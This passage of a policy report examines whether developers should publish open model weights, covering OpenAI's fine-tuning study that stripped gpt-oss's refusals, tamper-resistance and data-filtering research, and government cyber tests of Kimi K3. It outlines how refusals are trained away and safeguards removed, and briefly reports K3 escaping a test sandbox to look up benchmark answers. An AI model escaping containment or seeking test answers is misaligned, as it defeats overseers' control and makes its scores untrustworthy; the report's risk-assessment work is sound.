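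OpenAI therefore had to judge before publication how dangerous gpt-oss could be, including after other people modified it. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Other developers of open models had mostly measured how often the published version refused, which is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could make it do.

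### Testing the model as a misuser might alter it

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could, using a method they called *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further.

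The researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then rewarded it for succeeding at biology tasks using a web browser and, separately, at hacking exercises using ordinary computer tools. They used OpenAI's own training systems, which few outsiders could match. They published the method only in outline and did not release the altered models.

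OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's safety rules define a "High" level of danger, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had rated o3 below that level, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too. By then OpenAI was already selling a more dangerous product, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

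| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
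| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The altered model answered written questions well but fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, because the original gpt-oss had never refused those tests and browsing seldom helped. The model mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be acceptable to an attacker searching code on his own machine, but probably not to one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

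OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to release the model.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. That strengthens the study's conclusion, but other weaknesses make it less certain. An attacker with more patience might have got further with gpt-oss, because the researchers had limited training data, used simple tools, and did not try to put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out when it first trained the model.

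The biology tests were mostly harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon. Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that text is not the main thing attackers lack. They also need expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and they have to get past purchasing controls and screening by companies that make DNA to order. He wants Congress to strengthen such controls instead of restricting open models. Stronger controls would be worth having whatever happens to open models. But OpenAI tried to measure one of the obstacles he lists, practical expertise, and the altered gpt-oss did well on one of those tests.

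OpenAI also asked several outside reviewers to check the method, including METR (2025), the evaluation group whose staff later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI initially gave the reviewers a draft with preliminary results for a different model, the closed o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI lists which outside recommendations it adopted and which it did not. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights.

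OpenAI thus decided whether its own product was safe to release. It still did more than some competitors. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of that year without publishing any assessment under its own safety framework.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm if it is released minus the expected harm if it isn't, when people could still use other models, search engines and textbooks. A developer can therefore get very different estimates by changing which alternatives it counts.

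Gpt-oss added almost no dangerous capability compared with o3, and a little compared with other open models. It would have added much more compared with a world without language models. The comparison with o3 is the least suitable for measuring what the release added. OpenAI could monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so an open model with the same skills would be more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues allowed for jailbreaks by testing a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology requests, but most real attackers would have had to get past o3's safeguards first.

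Comparing a model with other open models has a different problem, which is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. Suppose that a test scores models from 0 to 100, that officials consider anything above 60 too dangerous to publish, and that the best open model scores 42. Seven developers then release models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have raised the top score by 21 points to 63, which is above the officials' limit.

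Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. In the example, an absolute limit would stop the seventh model, however small its improvement. It would also prevent a careless developer from making the next release look harmless. This mattered in practice for OpenAI because Chinese companies had published all three open models it used as baselines, and Moonshot published a stronger model, Kimi K3, in 2026.

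A single figure also doesn't show who gains from a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers how soon each group would get a comparable model without the release. A state or a rich criminal group might steal one, distil one or use a foreign equivalent, while casual criminals and small defenders have fewer options. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This is also the share of the model's usefulness to the group at that date that is due to the release.

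Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, a release would give the attackers 39% of the model's usefulness and the defenders 50%. Casual criminals, who could hardly get a substitute, would get nearly all of it from the release. These rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies Commey compares comes out best under some set of them. But the calculation does show that withholding a model is likely to hold back casual criminals more than sophisticated attackers. Keeping a model closed may therefore achieve a great deal if an amateur could do serious harm with it, but little if only a state could.

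### The value of waiting

A developer that cannot undo a release has a reason to delay it even when the release looks worthwhile on average. Suppose a new open-weight model has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 and otherwise yields a benefit of 150. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35, so a developer that considered only this choice would publish.

Now suppose the developer can first find out whether the model is safe, but the delay reduces the benefit to 120. It publishes the weights only if the model is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 120 = 108. The developer gives up 30 if the model is safe but avoids the loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe.

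If the model and the odds stayed the same but the developer could recall the model quickly enough to limit the loss to 100, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 100 = 125, which is better than waiting. A firm that hosts its model can therefore reasonably release it earlier than a firm that publishes weights, and learn from how people use it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open *option value*.

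The tests don't have to be perfect to justify waiting. If they catch a share *d* of dangerous models and never reject a safe one, waiting is worth 108 − 100 × (1 − *d*), or 8 + 100*d*. That exceeds the 35 from immediate release when *d* is more than 27%, so even tests that missed half of all dangerous models would justify the delay. But if the developer has no plan for using the time, *d* is zero and waiting is worth only 8, less than immediate release, because the developer has lost some of the benefit and learned nothing.

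Real developers don't know the odds. OpenAI's study gave the company reason to think gpt-oss was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but no probability to replace the 10%. The answer also depends heavily on the size of the worst loss, which is even harder to estimate.

A developer can also reduce the drawbacks of waiting by letting some people use the model in the meantime. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, on the grounds that the model could be used for harm as well as good. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and then more users got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations, so until then it could still decide to withhold them.

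The time is most useful if defenders can use the model before anyone else has it. In Commey's mathematical model, a head start succeeds only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take six months on average to deploy, attackers find substitutes at the rate given above, and the head start lasts six months, the chance of success is about 52%. Doubling the head start to a year raises it to 64%, while halving the defenders' average deployment time instead raises it to 74%. Project Glasswing's queue of unpatched flaws also suggests that faster deployment would help more than a longer head start.

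### When one developer decides for everyone

Waiting achieves much less if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, because the danger then exists anyway and the developer that waited has lost some of the benefit. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company is free to publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

This can happen even if every developer has good intentions. Suppose that ten companies have similar models, that publishing any of them would do more harm than good, and that each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. It would be 41% with five companies and 88% with twenty. The most optimistic company in effect decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas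 and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

The problem is worse for open weights than for hosted models, because the company that made the mistake can't correct it when the others object. An open-ecosystem strategy also increases the number of companies that can make the mistake, while the frontier-champion strategy reduces that number only in the United States.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should defer to the group more than they otherwise would. If a company could publish only when at least six of the ten agreed, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about one in 7,000. That figure is too optimistic for AI companies. They hire the same kinds of people, read the same research and use similar tests, so if one overlooks a danger, others probably will too.

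Established companies could also use a vote among competitors to keep a cheaper rival off the market and claim they were being cautious. Giving each company a veto would be worse. If ten companies each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, they would block about 65% of safe releases. A public body could decide without the same commercial motive, but it would have authority only over developers in its own country.

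The unilateralist's curse is a weak objection to the release of gpt-oss, because other developers had already released comparable open models and OpenAI had tested its own fairly hard. It is a stronger objection to releasing the first open model that can do something new and dangerous, because then one developer's decision changes what everyone else can do.

### Safeguards that survive a download

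Developers would have less need to wait if they could build safeguards that users could not remove. Such safeguards would have to be in the weights, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out separate classifiers like those on Fable 5.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried to produce models that had never learned the dangerous material. They searched a large collection of training text for words associated with biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two such words, which was 8% to 10% of the collection. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

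The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without the filters. Each had 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the harder version of a biology quiz, which kept them from comparing the possible answers, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

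To test how long the effect of filtering would last, the researchers trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still performed much worse on those subjects than the unfiltered one. The researchers estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to further training as the best safeguards that developers add after the main training.

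One of those other safeguards, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Even an honest user, such as a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its old notes, could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing.

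Filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the models found it easily. This is less serious than it sounds, because someone who already has the passage may not need much help from a model. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

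### What the filtering results leave open

The attack in this experiment took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, whereas Wallace and colleagues had imagined an attacker with millions of dollars to spend. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Those requirements might stop an amateur but would be very unlikely to stop a state.

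The finding that filtering did no other damage is also limited. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their general-knowledge tests because those subjects overlap with the material they had removed. A filtered model might well be less useful to a hospital's infectious-disease team, but the experiment did not measure how much less.

OpenAI's attempt at filtering was less successful. Before training gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The most likely explanation is that half of a large dataset is still plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cautions that developers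 disclose too little about their filters for precise comparisons.

It also suggests that filtering works best on whole fields of science and engineering. Filtering does much less against toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes, since neither requires specialised knowledge. Hacking is also hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A version of Mythos Preview that had never learned about software flaws would have been harmless, but it could not have helped Project Glasswing.

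Safeguards that rely on refusals have done badly in recent tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They searched for the most damaging version of each attack that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth, and scored how fully the model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Every model, including five that other researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it.

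This does not refute the results on filtering, because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models would refuse, and a filtered model may agree to help without knowing how. But it is a good reason to be careful with designers' claims about their own defences. Designers often report that a safeguard survives thousands of steps of further training, while other teams usually find that it survives several hundred. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the designers themselves. For now, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that somebody will remove the refusals.

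### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published their risk framework for open-weight models near the frontier. In it, Tse and colleagues say worst-case testing is necessary before release. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than they would a closed model.

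They explain this stricter standard partly by the fact that attackers can use each other's work. Most people could not strip the safeguards from a large model, but one professional team can do it and publish the altered version, which anyone with a suitable computer can then download. It was therefore sensible for OpenAI's study to use an expert attacker, even for judging the danger from amateurs.

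The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a model in the green zone if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. They should restrict or stage the release of a model in the yellow zone, and should not publish one in the red zone. If a developer discovers only after release that its model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting platforms, other companies and public defences to limit the harm. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether a series of small increases has changed what they can safely publish, which addresses the problem of the seven models.

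Based on OpenAI's evidence, gpt-oss would probably have been rated green in August 2025, because it was weaker than the best closed models and close in capability to models people could already download.

Other models would be harder to place, because the framework gives no numerical limits for the zones. Developers using it weigh a model's capability, likely users and setting against society's ability to cope with the harm. That ability differs greatly between countries, but published weights are available everywhere at once. A model might be acceptable in a country that screens every order for synthetic DNA but not in one that screens none.

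Developers would also choose the zone for their own models, and Z.AI, which helped write the rules, publishes some of the models those rules cover. The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to reconsider that omission, since OpenAI could lock away its research model afterwards only because it had never published the weights.

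The framework matters most in the yellow zone, where it offers developers much the same options that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, such as hosting the model and giving selected users access first. A developer can publish the weights later if its tests turn out better than it feared or if defences improve enough. Otherwise, it has to keep the model closed.

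## Kimi K3 and the limits of withholding American weights

Keeping a dangerous American model closed delays access to its capabilities only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and made it available through its own service. Moonshot reported that K3 beat every other open-weight model and most closed ones across dozens of tests. It published the weights eleven days later.

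K3 ranked fourth worldwide on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot's technical report placed it slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than twenty times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it, so a medical clinic could download K3 but would have to pay somebody else to host it.

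### What British and American testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, jointly tested K3's hacking abilities and published the results on 23 July, before the weights were released. Their main test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

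| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Before K3, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in. K3 was better, but it was still far behind the closed models at turning a flaw into a working attack.

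*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with American models that few people can use. The testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary customer who wanted help with an exploit might therefore have got more from K3 than from a stronger American model that refused.

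The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. The testers gave the model its initial access, the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm. These omissions matter because, as Woodward and Rogoyski report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had found that the models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

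One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45% at 95% confidence. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can retry without getting caught has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

The way K3 was hosted limited the testers to a few tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the model only as Moonshot served it, whereas OpenAI had tested how dangerous gpt-oss could be made before releasing it. An attacker who trained K3 further might do better than these results suggest.

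A second outside test had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before, but K3 produced no verified solution on Irregular's harder set of problems. Irregular is the contractor whose faulty set-up had let models from three American developers reach the internet during tests. In August, K3 also got out of a test sandbox and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

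### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. To measure the effect, it trained a second version with the material left in and gave both versions its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The second version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier K3 had solved 33.3%.

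The cuts thus removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the rest probably came with better general programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept and which no filter could remove without ruining the product. But the cuts did put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, at hacking. V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, lower than the uncut K3.1 Pro but higher than the released version.

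When Moonshot announced these figures, nobody outside the company had verified them. A table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If that score is comparable with the official test of K3, an open-weight model in October roughly matched the best American models of July. It may not be comparable, because scores can vary widely with the time, tools and number of attempts that testers allow.

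Moonshot's promise to avoid extending the absolute frontier is also weaker than it sounds, because that frontier moves whenever a competitor builds a more dangerous model, even if the competitor keeps the model closed. American progress on closed models therefore lets Moonshot publish more dangerous models without breaking its promise.

### How far behind are the open models?

Estimates of the open-closed gap range from a few weeks to most of a year, and some are not in units of time at all:

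| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of general ability | About four months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Four months for GLM-5.2, five for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI's simulated company network | Almost seven months for GLM-5.2 |
| ExploitBench, July 2026 | 44 percentage points for Kimi K3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, October 2026 | 0.7 percentage points for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Moonshot's figures |

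Much of the difference comes from which skill is tested. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Moonshot's customers pay for coding, so the company has good reason to work hardest on it. A model can be excellent at writing programs and still fail at the later stages of an attack.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how the gap is estimated in months. The institute gave open and closed models the same 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and matched each open model to the closed model with the closest results. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so the gap was four months. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence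 because it has fewer such exercises, and a model may stall there because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. For most of 2025, AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months.

The gap in points can grow while the gap in months stays the same. If closed models improve by two points a month and open models follow five months behind, the closed models are ten points ahead. If the closed models speed up to eight points a month, their lead eventually grows to 40 points, even though the open models still reach every level five months later. This may be one reason K3 looked so far behind in July. The best closed models had made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen, beginning with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

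A gap in months also covers only abilities that open models have already matched, so nobody can measure the lag behind Mythos Preview until an open model equals it. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether one will soon repeat that advance. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. K3.1 Pro appeared at the end of that period, but only an independent test could show whether it does.

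The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. K3.1 Pro nearly equalled Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench a month after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, but the public could download K3.1 Pro only after six weeks. A hospital might need several more months to install it. American companies also use their models internally before announcing them, so the lag between what the best laboratory has and what anyone can download is longer than any of these figures.

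AISI's estimate is probably the most useful for a government planning its defences, because it concerns the danger the government wants to prepare for and comes from a tester with no model to sell. But the government shouldn't treat the lower figure as a guaranteed period of safety.

### Who uses the Chinese models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in Hugging Face downloads. Over the preceding year, Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American models for just under 16%. The figures are now old, but because they predate K3, they show that Chinese companies won users without a near-frontier model.

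Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts, and a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to a million people. A download of a tiny model to a student's laptop counts the same as a download of a model as large as K3. The counts also exclude Chinese users who download from Chinese platforms.

Routing services provide better evidence because they handle requests instead of files. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *State of AI* (2025). Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over a year and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. More than half of open-model traffic was role-play, such as interactive fiction, which has little to do with officials' concerns about dependence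 on China.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They chose a service designed to make switching between models easy, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a large bank is. OpenRouter's data leave out requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and models that people run on their own machines. The second omission matters more for Chinese open models, since privacy is one of the main reasons to download them.

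Neither kind of data identifies models inside other products. In March 2026 Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users might have believed Composer 2 was an American model, and in a sense it was, because Cursor had trained it much further. The licence for K3.1 Pro requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but smaller products can use it without disclosing it.

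Price explains some of the appeal. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, so the saving is smaller for anyone who needs the attack or repair to work. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, a fifth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 at launch.

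Withholding American weights does not remove the demand that these figures reflect. A hospital that needs to keep its records on its own machines cannot use a closed American model, so it will choose from the models it can download. Its options include some from outside China. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro.

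### Did Moonshot copy its way to the frontier?

American companies and officials offer two explanations for Moonshot's rapid progress, and both imply that the United States could slow it. The first is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

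Outsiders cannot easily check the accusation because they don't have Anthropic's records. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and has campaigned for measures against distillation. But the accusation is specific, and distillation is cheap and hard to prevent, so it would be surprising if no Chinese company had tried it.

It is harder to say how much distillation helped. If each exchange contained 3,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which it says it trained an earlier model, Kimi K2. Distillation is therefore an unlikely source of K3's general knowledge. But it could have greatly improved K3's reasoning or tool use, because developers teach these skills late in training with far fewer examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason.

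K3's release date is evidence against Moonshot having copied from the very latest models. K3 came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, because the Commerce Department's order had kept it off the market for most of June. Moonshot would have had little time to learn from Fable 5, though it could have learned from older Claude models.

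The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American services block many hacking requests, so a company training on their answers would collect much good code but few working exploits. K3.1 Pro makes distillation less convincing as a full explanation. If Moonshot's figures are right, the model more than doubled K3's score on exploiting flaws after Moonshot had removed hacking material. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without a teacher model, because the model learns from its own successful and failed attempts.

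The other explanation is chips. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Examining K3 cannot settle this, because nobody can tell from a model's weights which chips it was trained on. Finding Nvidia chips in a Moonshot data centre would not prove the accusation either, because they might have been bought legally. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2 on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, and since January 2026 the United States has considered some sales of more advanced chips to China case by case.

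Officials would need purchase records, shipping documents or testimony to settle the matter. If the officials are right, better enforcement could slow Moonshot's next training run, possibly by a lot, because reinforcement learning on the scale of K3.1 Pro needs enormous computing power. It would do nothing about the weights Moonshot has already published, and it might not keep Chinese companies from running them. Huawei said its Ascend chips could run K3.1 Pro on the day the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026).

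Moonshot's own explanation is that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computing, though "intelligence" here means scores on a set of benchmarks. It published parts of the supporting software along with the weights, so other engineers can examine some of its methods. Distillation, chips and better engineering could all have contributed, and no public evidence separates their effects. Policymakers who favor withholding American weights should therefore not assume that stopping distillation and cutting off access to chips would restore a lead of one or two years.

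### Whom withholding delays

Even if rivals catch up quickly, withholding weights may delay some people more than others. In Commey's model, how much each group loses depends on how quickly it finds a substitute. He assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. He also discounts the future at 35% a year, so early access counts for more than late access.

If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ and the discount rate is ρ, withholding makes it lose a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the value it would have gained from immediate release. Attackers lose 0.35/(0.95 + 0.35), or 27%, and defenders lose 0.35/(0.70 + 0.35), or 33%. Whatever the exact numbers, attackers lose a smaller share than defenders whenever they find substitutes faster.

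The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, releasing the model would have added 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. This could happen if trusted access works well, since a bank that qualifies for Mythos 5 hardly needs an open model.

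A release also helps casual criminals and ordinary users, so neither result is enough to decide whether to release. Commey therefore compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with removable safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model hosted in 18%, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7%.

These shares depend on the ranges Commey assumed, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When he widened the ranges, the share for hosting rose to 32%, and when he narrowed them it fell to 8%. The assumed amount of casual misuse had a particularly large effect on which policy won. Hosting won in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and in 38% in the highest quarter.

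The model also treats attackers' and defenders' searches for a substitute as independent, but a Chinese release such as Kimi K3 offers both groups the same substitute on the same day. Any difference between them then depends on how quickly each can find 64 chips and people who know how to use them, and a criminal group may be no better at this than a hospital.

The model also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or not. In July, K3 was adequate for some attacks on weakly defended networks but not for taking over a browser. Commey acknowledges that one AI model can replace another for some tasks but not others, so an official would have to repeat the calculation for each dangerous ability.

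### What a few months are worth

The benefit of withholding an American model depends heavily on how soon a rival publishes a similar one. Suppose releasing the model would do 20 units of harm a month, after subtracting its benefits. Withholding it for 24 months prevents 480 units of harm if nobody else publishes anything similar. If a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model after four months, people can do the same harm with that model from then on, and withholding prevents only 80 units.

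Withholding prevents more harm if the rival's model is less capable. If that model does 12 units of harm a month instead of 20, the American release would still have added 8 units in each of the remaining 20 months, so withholding prevents 80 + 160 = 240 units. The situation in July was closer to this case, since an open release of a model like Mythos 5 would have added a lot to what people could do with K3.

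Rivals may also become slower to publish. In October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether the draft would cover the weights of a general model. If the draft rules delayed the release of the equal model in the example from four months to ten, withholding would save 200 units instead of 80.

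Supporters of withholding reply that even four months can be valuable if defenders use them. Suppose defenders repair enough software in that time to halve the harm over the following 20 months. That would prevent a further 200 units of harm, for a total of 280. This estimate is somewhat generous, because defenders would also repair software after an immediate release, although they would be under attack while doing so. It also assumes that they would work faster than they have in Project Glasswing, where most of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software were still unpatched after seven months. AISI similarly concludes from its own figures that defenders have a short time to prepare and should start with basic security.

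Another reply is that American releases could help the rival release its next model sooner. A company with the weights can train them further, study how they work and generate as many answers as it likes without an account that somebody can close. Commey notes that American support for open models may help defenders at home while speeding up the development of substitutes abroad. If a release let a rival publish its next, more dangerous model three months sooner, and that model did an extra 30 units of harm a month, the release would cause another 90 units of harm. Withholding would then prevent 170 units, about twice the figure from the simple calculation.

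How seriously to take this depends on which weights an American company would publish. Moonshot would learn little from a model weaker than K3.1 Pro, while American hospitals and software companies would gain an alternative to Chinese models. Publishing a model like Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra would give Moonshot an ability it may not yet have, and defenders would lose whatever time they have left. The United States can therefore publish more than it does now and still have good reason to withhold its best models, as long as it regularly checks how good the free alternatives have become.

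## The White House exemption for open models

The White House has a programme for reviewing powerful American models before release, but it reportedly covers only closed ones. The programme began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic warned about Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. Under the order, a developer can let the government examine a new frontier model for up to 30 days before passing it to "trusted partners", who get early access to protect critical infrastructure.

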